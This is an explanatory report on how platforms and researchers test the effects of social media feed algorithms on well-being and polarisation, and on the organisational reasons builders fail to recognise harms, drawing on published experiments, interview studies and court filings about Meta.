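Effects on how people feel tend to be small, so it is important to know how small an effect a test can detect. Suppose that each group has n users and that the true effect is d standard deviations. The difference between the two averages varies by chance, with a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/n). By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 per cent chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. This gives

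d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8²/d² ≈ 16/d²

| True effect (SD) | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 0.005 | 640,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect a tenth of the size requires a hundred times as many users. The sleep-reminder experiment, with 100,000 users in each group, could detect effects on logged behaviour of about 0.013 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.005 would take about 640,000 in each group. A large platform can easily log the clicks of that many users, but to measure well-being it has to survey them. If 2 per cent answer, it has to survey 32 million in each group.

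In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being after six months of "meaningful social interactions". This was a fairly sensitive test. If the two groups were the same size, it had a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.018 standard deviations. But few teams can run a survey like that for each launch. A Facebook document from 2020 describes measures of users' feelings about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

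Questions about specific experiences are more useful than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2 per cent fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, although general well-being didn't measurably change. Meta also regularly asked users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to raise teenagers' general well-being.

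### Averages that hide small groups

Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1 per cent may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users. Suppose that a million people each use an app for 60 minutes a day, and a new ranking adds six minutes for 100,000 of them and nothing for the rest. The average rises by 0.6 minutes, or 1 per cent, just as it would if everyone had stayed 36 seconds longer.

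Harms are also much harder to detect when they affect only a small share of users. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations on a tenth of users is an average effect of 0.005 across all users, so a test of the average needs 640,000 people in each arm. If the team knows in advance which users to look at, then for each arm it needs only 6,400 of them, which it can find among 64,000 ordinary users.

Often the team doesn't know which users a change might harm. Diet videos may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and a platform usually has no record of who has one. Checking every group the team can think of is unreliable because it produces false positives. If a change has no effect on anyone and the team tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect.

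Practitioners disagree about how often this matters. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they often see large differences in effects between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users. Others find that most changes affect most groups by a similar percentage. Even a similar percentage change can have very unequal absolute effects. A 10 per cent rise in hostile posts means 20 more a day for someone who sees 200 a day, but one more every five days for someone who sees two a day. YouTube tried to address this by designing a change to reduce the amount of "unhealthy" content watched by the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it, rather than the average across all users.

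### Spillovers between users and creators

The sample-size formula assumes that the two groups don't affect each other, but on a social network they do. Suppose a new ranking increases hostile comments by 10 per cent among the people who get it. Their friends in the comparison group read these comments and some reply in kind, so hostile comments there rise by 4 per cent. The test then shows a difference of about 6 per cent. After the launch, everyone has the new ranking and people provoke each other, so the full rise may be greater than 10 per cent.

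Creators' responses to a new ranking also reach both the treatment and control groups, and many may come only after the test. A publisher has little reason to adapt before the launch if only a few people in its audience have the new ranking. Milli and colleagues call these "general equilibrium" effects, a term from economics, and note that experiments on individual users' feeds do not measure them.

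Su and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing a platform's videos as well as its users, but a network of friends is much harder to divide. A company could change the feed for everyone in some cities and nobody in others. Friends and local publishers would then mostly be in the same group, but the company would be comparing perhaps a hundred cities instead of millions of people, so it could detect only large effects.

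### The 2020 election experiments

Outside researchers have run experiments on whether feeds change people's political attitudes, which product teams rarely test. In the best-known studies, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say on the analysis. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who found the work rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

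In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and the table shows the main results for Facebook.

| Outcome | Chronological feed compared with the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 20% lower |
| Share of posts from untrustworthy sources | About 70% higher |
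| Share of uncivil posts | Almost halved |
| Share from politically like-minded sources | 48.1%, against 53.7% |
| Share from sources on the other side | 18.7%, against 20.7% |
| Polarisation, political knowledge, turnout | No significant difference |

Although the feed changed a great deal, attitudes did not detectably change. But some of the changes in the feed may have worked against each other. Participants saw more political and untrustworthy posts, which might make people more hostile, and fewer uncivil posts, which might make them less hostile. Some participants also spent more time on other platforms with their own ranking algorithms. Iyer reports increases of 36 per cent on TikTok and 20 per cent on YouTube.

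Another experiment in the project tested the theory that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) took a sample of 23,377 users and, for a random part of it, lowered the ranking of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups. These posts fell from 53.7 per cent of what people saw to 36.2 per cent. People were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes listed in advance, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Others in the project removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also found no significant change in polarisation.

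### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During these experiments, Meta also changed the ordinary feed that the comparison groups used. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" changes around the election. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* describes these as emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes, though they had warned that their results might have differed with another ranking system.

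Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24 per cent after 3 November 2020, a period covering slightly more than half of the experiment. They argue that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the ordinary feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one.

A rough calculation suggests that the measures explain only part of the ordinary feed's advantage. In the experiment, its share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower than the chronological feed's. If the chronological share is 100, the ordinary share is about 59. Reversing a 24 per cent drop raises it to 59/0.76, or about 78, which is still 22 per cent below the chronological share. This calculation favours the critics by assuming that the drop lasted for the whole experiment. But Bagchi and colleagues note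 that false claims may have surged after the election, in which case the measures had a larger effect than 24 per cent. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used an independent organisation's ratings of news outlets.

The dispute also affects how to interpret the results on attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was unusually cautious for part of the time, so we may learn little from it about the algorithm Facebook uses in an ordinary month. These researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't do the same for changes to their ranking. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could therefore improve its algorithm while outsiders are studying it. They don't claim that Meta made its changes to influence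 the study, and the election is enough to explain the timing.

### Reranking hostile posts

Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues instead changed how much people saw of one type of post. They did not need the platform's permission because they built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed as it loaded. A language model scored the posts for antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved high-scoring posts up or down.

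The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. People who saw fewer of these posts felt more than 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Participants' anger and sadness changed too. According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, the researchers compared the effect to about three years of change in polarisation, but did not know whether it lasted.

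Long-run data support the comparison. The economist Levi Boxell and colleagues measured the gap between how warmly Americans feel towards their own party and towards the other. They found that it grew from about 25 points in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, or 0.6 points a year. The total increase was 1.08 standard deviations, so a shift of 2 points is about 0.09 standard deviations. In the Meta experiments, effects on polarisation were typically smaller than 0.05 standard deviations.

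The difference may be due to what each team changed. Hostile political posts are probably a small part of most people's Facebook feeds, and a chronological feed doesn't specifically remove them. Timing may also matter, since an effect seen within ten days could be a passing mood. The extension worked only on X in a web browser, so the results may not apply to people who use X only on their phones. Still, this is good evidence that ranking can change how people feel about their political opponents, at least briefly. In their 2024 preprint, the researchers reported no significant change in the usual measures of engagement.

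A longer experiment, described in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that such effects are not limited to ten days or to X. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people across three platforms to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives reduced polarisation on the index the researchers had chosen in advance.

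William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues ran an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). Ranking by engagement showed people more toxic political content and more moralised, emotional posts about opposing groups. A redesigned ranking and a chronological feed showed less of both, and people still had a positive experience of the platform, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

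### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments took people who had long used an algorithmic feed and switched the algorithm off. If the algorithm had already influenced them in a lasting way, switching it off might change little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one.

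Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

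Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 27 per cent more posts by political activists, but 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. Some people whose algorithm was switched on started to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists would stay in it if the user later switched the algorithm off. By the end, the chronological feed these participants would have seen contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, though few participants supplied these data.

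This could explain why switching the algorithm off at Facebook did so little. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently from everyone else. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

The estimate is also less certain than the one for switching off, because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. With about 600 people in each group, the formula above gives a detectable effect of 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers could detect smaller effects by adjusting for what they already knew about participants, but the plausible range still runs from 0.04 to 0.21. When a study can only just detect an effect, its estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

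Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties, which party people identified with, or their well-being. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. It may be specific to X in 2023, since another company's algorithm might favour different accounts or none.

### The case that the harms are overstated

The Niskanen Center's podcast with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, suggests in its introduction to the Meta studies that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation. The case for this view is strong because it rests on three very different changes to people's feeds. Researchers removed the algorithm, reduced posts from like-minded sources by a third, and removed reshares. Each change affected what people saw, but none detectably affected polarisation. If feeds were a powerful cause of hostility, at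 least one of these changes should have made a visible difference.

The content of feeds also makes large effects less likely. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook, and news 6.7 per cent. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. People also hear about politics from television, family and colleagues, and it is hard to change anyone's mind during a presidential campaign.

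The history of polarisation doesn't match the history of social media very well. In the United States, polarisation was rising for decades before social media existed. Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. When they compared a dozen countries, polarisation rose in some and fell in others, although people in all of them had taken up the same platforms.

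Experiments on individual users would miss effects on creators, but some evidence suggests these effects are not large. The media researchers Juliane Lischka and Marcel Garz followed 37 German news outlets for 54 months and found no increase in clickbait on Twitter when it introduced algorithmic ranking. Removing algorithms could also do harm. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, and Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 8 per cent more "marginally abusive" posts than other users. In both cases, the company's ordinary ranking included measures to limit low-quality content.

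This case is convincing against the claim that feed algorithms are the main cause of American polarisation, but less so against smaller or more specific claims. The comparison of demographic groups ends in 2012, before some platforms had introduced algorithmic feeds. The German study covers clickbait, while the publishers and parties who complained to Facebook described divisive content. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they changed the amount of hostile content directly.

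### What a null result can exclude

A null result means that zero is within the range of effects compatible with the data, not that the effect is zero. The result is useful for ruling out effects outside that range. The Meta experiments rule out large changes in the average adult user's attitudes from a few months with a different feed. Any prediction that a chronological feed would noticeably calm American politics by the end of 2020 was wrong, at least if only some users got one.

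Slow effects are much harder to rule out. American polarisation grew by 1.08 standard deviations in 42 years, or about 0.003 every six weeks. Suppose feeds had caused all of that growth, and changing someone's feed stopped further growth without undoing what had already happened. A six-week experiment would then need about 1.8 million people in each group to detect the difference. The Meta experiments had tens of thousands of participants, so they can't exclude this extreme theory. The evidence against it comes from comparisons between countries and age groups.

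Small average effects can also matter in a large population. Suppose that hostility follows a bell curve among 100 million users, and that people more than two standard deviations above the average sometimes threaten their opponents. If a feed makes everyone more hostile by 0.03 standard deviations, an amount that few experiments could detect, the number of people above that threshold rises by about 167,000. In reality, the increase in hostility might occur mostly among people far from the threshold, and the average alone can't show whether it does.

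The field experiments described here also studied adults and mostly measured political attitudes. They provide almost no evidence about whether recommendations keep children awake or make an eating disorder worse. It would therefore be a mistake to cite them as proof that a feed is safe for children, or to cite the hostile posts on X as proof that it harms teenagers.

If a study could not have detected an effect, its failure to find one is not evidence that the effect exists. A better test of long-term influence would assign people to different feeds when they join a platform, before they have chosen whom to follow, and survey them for several years. It would also have to change the feeds of whole communities to capture how creators respond. Outside researchers can rerank posts with a browser extension, but an experiment on that scale would need a platform to cooperate and to agree not to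 change the comparison feed without telling the researchers.

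## Why builders do not recognise harms

A platform's experiments detect only the harms that somebody has thought to measure, and the people who choose the measures are mostly those who build the system. An unrecognised harm is one that is occurring but has not been identified as a harm by those responsible for the system. Merton's categories of ignorance, error and immediate interest cover most failures to recognise harm in general terms. Researchers who have interviewed builders, or spent time in their offices, give a more detailed account. The causes they describe include habits of thought that would mislead a developer working alone, and ways of dividing and rewarding work that would hamper even a team whose members all reasoned perfectly.

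### Judging users by oneself

People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing an advertising board. Those who agreed expected most other students to agree, and those who refused expected most to refuse. A developer who watches three videos and puts the phone away may likewise underestimate how many users can't stop watching.

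The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork with American developers of music recommendation systems between 2011 and 2016. The developers were mostly white men in their thirties, according to CASTAC (2023), an anthropology blog. They had plenty of opportunity to misjudge listeners unlike themselves, but their demographics don't show that they did.

Builders appear to rely on their own intuition to decide which harms to look for. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), engineers at large platforms said that their first tests for unfairness came from past projects and were "intuition-based". Such tests will find problems the engineer has met before, but may miss others.

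One has to look outside recommendation systems for a case in which a team's make-up led to harm. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities for *That's important, but*. One interviewee attributed a result that users found "deeply offensive" to a past team's lack of diversity, and has since worked with more diverse teams and involved users in design. Large platforms record what millions of people do, which can help them notice harms that a small research group might miss, but only if the records contain some sign of the harm.

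### What the dashboard shows

For years, developers judged recommendation systems by how well they predicted the ratings that users would give. The usual measure was root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

If a system predicts ratings of 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films and the user gives 5, 3 and 3, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is about 1.3. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut its RMSE by 10 per cent, but it never used the winning algorithm. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) describes how the measure lost favour. People gave the same film different ratings on different days, and surveys showed that beyond a certain point lower error did not make users more satisfied. Streaming companies began to measure time spent, return visits and length of subscription instead. Start-ups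 often displayed these figures on screens around the office.

Developers discovered the fault in RMSE because researchers had compared it with a separate measure of satisfaction. Faults in the newer metrics were harder to detect because developers took continued use as a sign of satisfaction, so someone who keeps listening and regrets it looks like a success. People who leave in disgust soon stop adding to the logs, while those who stay, as Seaver points out, leave more and more traces.

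In spring 2021, Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners at a Chinese platform for ordering meals and other local services, and 20 people who used such services. They compared the two groups in *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022). The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects.

| Subject | Practitioners | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ranking scores, clicks and purchases | Time taken to find something good; how far the bad suggestions miss |
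| Variety | Matters, but comes after accuracy | Some put it ahead of accuracy and complain of boredom |
| Privacy | Use only permitted data, with identifying details removed | Some object to the system inferring things about them at all |
| Explanations | Short labels such as "delicious and hygienic" should build trust | Many had not noticed the labels or found them uninformative |
| Fairness | Similar shops get similar exposure; users get information of similar quality | Worry most about price discrimination and inappropriate promotion |

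The engineers' main test on past data was a score called AUC. For one user, it is the share of all pairs of a liked and a disliked item in which the model ranks the liked item higher. If a user likes two of five dishes and the model ranks those two first and third, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the score is 0.83. The score is the same whether the user finds the second dish unappealing or feels sick at the sight of it. One user told Chen and colleagues that seeing a certain food in the list made them feel sick and put them off eating altogether. On a video service, a diet clip shown to someone with an eating disorder would count as an ordinary miss, or as a hit if the person watched it.

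These practitioners were aware of some of the problems that affect users. One said that people would leave if the suggestions were all alike, and another worried about filter bubbles. They had put off improving novelty because they had no good way to measure it. In this case, the team's metrics had more effect on what it worked on than on what its members knew.

The study covers one platform, seven of its 20 users were students, and some of the researchers already worked with practitioners at platforms of this type. Even so, attention to dashboards is the best-supported cognitive cause, because Seaver observed it among people who build recommendation systems, as did Chen and colleagues.

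### Reasons to think that all is well

People usually ask for less evidence when they like a conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Someone who has spent a year on a product would like to conclude that it is harmless.

All 20 computer scientists who spoke to Do and colleagues said it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. Yet none routinely tried to anticipate them. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none. Many argued that their work was unlikely to do harm because they meant it to do good. One professor saw no point in worrying about negative consequences, since the research was designed to reduce an existing problem. Others said their prototypes were too obscure for anyone to misuse, though none could say at what stage a project would become worth checking.

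The interviewees were university researchers, and Do and colleagues suspect that companies have more reason to look for side effects, because their products reach more people and they face more public anger. The interviews also can't separate motivated reasoning from inexperience. Several researchers said they had never learned how to look for side effects, which might lead to the same answers.

Seaver's fieldwork provides some evidence from recommendation teams. The chief scientist of a personalised radio company, whom Seaver calls Mike, described the job as making sure the music was "awesome". Mike also said that the aim with new listeners was to "get them addicted", and seemed to see no conflict between the two. Seaver argues that treating retention as satisfaction eased a tension between developers, who wanted to help users, and business staff, who wanted to capture them. If staying counts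 as being satisfied, developers do not have to choose between these aims. This is an interpretation of what people said, and Mike may not have meant "addicted" seriously.

### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The rubber seals in the booster rockets were not supposed to erode. When engineers found erosion after an early flight, they analysed it and judged the remaining margin safe, and the flights continued. Each safe return made the next damaged seal easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, staff mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk shifted.

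Ordinary A/B testing could produce a similar drift on a platform, because each test compares a new version with the current one. Suppose a company blocks any change that raises complaints about harassment by more than 3 per cent. Over two years it launches ten changes, each of which raises complaints by 2 per cent. Each change passes, but together they raise complaints by 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). By the tenth test, both the current version and the new one would fail a comparison with the original. The company could detect the rise if it kept a group of users on the original version throughout and counted their complaints.

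The idea that builders grow used to problems was borrowed from spaceflight, and none of the interview studies followed a recommendation team through a series of launches. The closest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues. One engineer said that finding new biases after deployment was "not rare", and interviewees generally didn't treat unfairness as an emergency the way they treated an outage. They may have grown used to the problems, or the problems may have been minor.

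### Review that comes late

Even if every engineer avoided these errors, a company would still have to get the right information to somebody with the time and authority to act on it. Yan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this works in recommendation teams. Over three weeks in 2022, they interviewed 11 practitioners who helped build recommendation systems at seven companies, each serving more than a billion customers a year. The interviews were about fairness, such as whether different groups of users get equally good recommendations, or whether popular creators crowd out the rest.

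| Stage | Engineers' main task | Other teams | Fairness work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototyping | Obtain and prepare data | Legal and data teams | Lawyers rule out some kinds of data; engineers guess where bias may lie and write measures for it |
| Internal | Build the model and test it on past data | Mostly the engineers alone | Engineers check their measures and search by hand for odd results |
| Collaborative | Test the model on real users, then keep it running | Fairness team | The fairness team comments and the engineers respond |

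Every interviewee's company had a fairness team, but it typically got involved only after online testing had begun. Most interviewees said they could decide whether to follow its advice. One engineer explained that if the team wanted them to remove one input, they would normally just do it, but a fix that took a lot of work would need "another broader discussion". So builders are most likely to follow advice that requires little change. A flaw in the training target, such as rewarding comments that turn out to be quarrels, takes a lot of work to correct and is therefore easy to postpone.

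Some of the delay is reasonable because past data can't show how people will respond to a new system, so the first real evidence comes from the online test. Yan and colleagues recommend involving fairness teams sooner, which several engineers also wanted. That should help with flaws a reviewer could spot in the design, but less with harms that emerge only as users and the system react to each other.

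All 11 participants spent a tenth of their time or less on fairness, which is at most four hours in a 40-hour week, while more than half of their time went on building and testing models. Two engineers said they had thousands of groups of users to consider. At five minutes per group, checking 2,000 groups would take 167 hours, or about 42 weeks at four hours a week, and the model would have changed long before the engineer finished.

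The engineers got on much better with lawyers than with fairness teams, although lawyers also restricted what they could do. Lawyers joined at the start, gave reasons and issued clear instructions. Fairness teams sometimes used unfamiliar terms or commented on designs that the engineers had already replaced. This suggests that engineers don't resent outside control as such. But lawyers can be clear partly because a law or company policy has already defined what is forbidden, and no such rule exists for a harm that nobody has yet recognised.

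Poor documentation adds to the problem. About half of the interviewees had trouble reusing fairness measures from earlier projects, because they could find the old code but not the reasoning behind it. They typically wrote more than five new measures per project. A team can therefore repeat a harm that an earlier team had already found and fixed.

The study is small and covers only fairness, so it offers little evidence about effects such as lost sleep. Yan and colleagues did not interview any lawyers or fairness staff, whose accounts might differ. All 11 practitioners said they spent no more than a tenth of their time on fairness, but even if they had been a random sample, up to 24 per cent of all such practitioners could be spending more. The 11 were volunteers and probably more interested in fairness than most of their colleagues, so ordinary practice may be worse than they described.

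### Launches, targets and nobody's job

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a broader study of technology companies, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviewees did not work specifically on recommendation, so applying their accounts to recommendation systems is also an extrapolation.

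Few of the people the interviewees dealt with were hostile to ethics. However, product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. Teams often asked for an ethics review at the end of a project, when the model was ready and any serious objection meant delay. Reviews went better at the design stage. Some product teams also feared that changes made for ethical reasons would make their models less accurate, although one interviewee who had worked on many such changes hadn't found this.

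Pay and promotion also gave builders little reason to look for harms. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. One said that staff earned rewards for revenue, launches and clicks. Almost every meeting of ethics staff that the researchers attended included discussion of how to add a measure of ethics to annual performance reviews. When reviews are based on launches, an engineer who spends a month establishing that a feature is harmless gets little credit for that work.

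Targets also affect how much proof a warning needs. An intern at a company that depended on engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing the platform down. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this. Clicks are far easier to measure than well-being, so demanding equal proof from those who want to launch and those who warn of harm favours launching.

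Some practitioners don't try to measure a harm unless they can see how to fix it. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) heard this from several of the 12 people they interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. The interviewees evaluated products based on language models, not recommendation systems. This is a sensible way for one busy person to prioritise, but if a whole company does it, the harms that would require the deepest changes go unmeasured.

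It is also often unclear whose job it is to look for harms. The people who spoke to Metcalf and colleagues struggled to say where ethics belonged, since legal, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design all had some claim to it. Several of the university researchers in Do and colleagues' study relied on their ethics boards to catch wider social harms, although American rules exclude such harms from the boards' reviews. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at big technology companies about responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their company. This is weak evidence, because with six answers the true share of managers who have heard of one could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

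Frequent reorganisations make it even harder to keep track of who knows what. The intern had three different bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Ethics staff who had spent months winning a product team's trust could lose that trust when the company moved people around.

### The cost of raising a problem

Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they had to persuade others, and they took personal risks in doing so. One told Ali and colleagues that "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do", because the company's process had no place for it. Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and then have to act as a whistleblower with no protection.

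Several interviewees thought the pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups. A Black woman who had worked at several technology companies said that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work. She often felt obliged to speak up, and had to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. If the people most likely to notice a harm also suffer the most for reporting it, a company will hear about fewer harms than its staff have seen.

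These are accounts of perceived risk, mostly from people whose job was to raise objections. Ali and colleagues didn't count how often anyone suffered for speaking up, and they heard from very few managers. But fear can silence people even if retaliation is rare.

Some staff protect themselves by choosing their words carefully. One woman said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This won their cooperation, but it may also mean that a team fixes a defect without learning that it was harming anyone.

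### How the causes combine

A mental habit that would cause modest trouble in one person can make a company's checks much less effective when everyone shares it. Suppose an engineer, an analyst, a reviewer and an executive each look at a change, and each misses half of all harms. If their mistakes are independent, all four miss the same harm only about 6 per cent of the time. But if they all rely on the same dashboard, they all miss the harms it doesn't show, and the company misses 50 per cent. Adding a fifth person who uses that dashboard makes no difference.

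Organisational causes can then keep builders from noticing the harm, as in this invented example. A shopping app starts recommending "mystery boxes", sealed parcels of unknown goods, to people who have bought them before. The engineers have bought one or two for fun and can't imagine anyone getting into debt over them. Purchases and return visits rise, which everyone takes to mean that customers are satisfied. The fairness reviewer joins during the online test and suggests a monthly spending limit. That would take six weeks to build, and the launch is in nine days, so the product manager schedules a discussion for the next quarter. Before then, a reorganisation moves the manager to another product. The new team inherits the code but not the reviewer's note, and treats the current level of spending as normal. When a customer service agent reports several desperate emails, an analyst checks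 average spending and finds that it has barely changed.

Nobody in this story lied or ignored a harm they had recognised. The engineers' failure to imagine the harm mattered because no metric revealed it, and the reviewer's good idea failed because it came nine days before a deadline. Either an earlier review or a chart of the heaviest spenders might have prevented the harm.

Managers can also take a lack of reported problems as evidence that nothing is wrong. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", although academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times. If staff are afraid to report problems, such managers will grow more confident the longer no one speaks up.

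### Companies that pay people to look

Large platforms, however, employ many people to find these harms. All 11 of Yan and colleagues' interviewees had a fairness team, and other companies have integrity, safety and well-being researchers. Facebook's own analysts uncovered the problem with the "angry" emoji, and companies have documented other harms internally. A company that has paid for such research cannot plausibly say that nobody knew, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

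A company can find a harm without the people who control the ranking recognising it. The finding may never reach them, or may reach them in a form that they don't accept as evidence. Having specialist teams can even make this more likely, if engineers assume that somebody else is checking for harms.

Such teams may also be better at finding familiar harms than new ones. Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that outside pressure was a main reason their job existed. A team set up after a scandal over election interference will probably look for election interference. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that the industry's older commitments may absorb its ethics work: meritocracy (the belief that talented people deserve to decide), technological solutionism (that every problem has a technical fix) and market fundamentalism (that markets are the best judge of value). A specialist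 who shares those beliefs may propose a better filter when the right answer is to drop the feature. One interviewee saw it as his job to resist the assumption that product teams know best how to define a problem.

Some companies have better procedures. A few people told Ali and colleagues that their companies required an impact assessment at the start of each project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. Most described nothing that formal.

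Interviews can't settle how far ignorance explains a particular harm, because people may misremember what they knew or prefer not to say. Dated documents are better evidence. Suppose a researcher reports in March that a feature is hurting some users, and the product manager extends it to everyone in June. If the report never left the research department, the separation between departments explains the failure. If the manager read the report but doubted it because clicks were up, attention to the dashboard is a good explanation. If the manager believed the report and extended the feature anyway, the harm was recognised, and the explanation is that the company gave another goal priority.

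## What companies knew about harms, and how they acted

Lawsuits in the United States have made public many dated internal documents from Meta and a few from other platforms. Critics use them to argue that companies knew about and accepted many of the effects they now call unintended. To prove this about a particular harm, a critic has to show that the harm was real and that someone who could change the product received the evidence, believed it, and went ahead anyway.

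Court cases produce statements that carry different weight. An allegation is one side's account. Testimony is a witness's account under oath, which the other side can challenge. A finding is a decision by a judge or jury. A settlement ends a case without deciding who was right.

### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

In Project Mercury, a research programme dating from 2019, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) covers the claims of lawyers for American school districts, who quote internal documents in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work, blamed the results on the "existing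 media narrative" about the company, and published nothing.

The lawyers also quote two unnamed Meta employees. One, a researcher, insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The other worried that if Meta stayed silent, it would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were bad and kept it to themselves. The lawyers say Meta nevertheless told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

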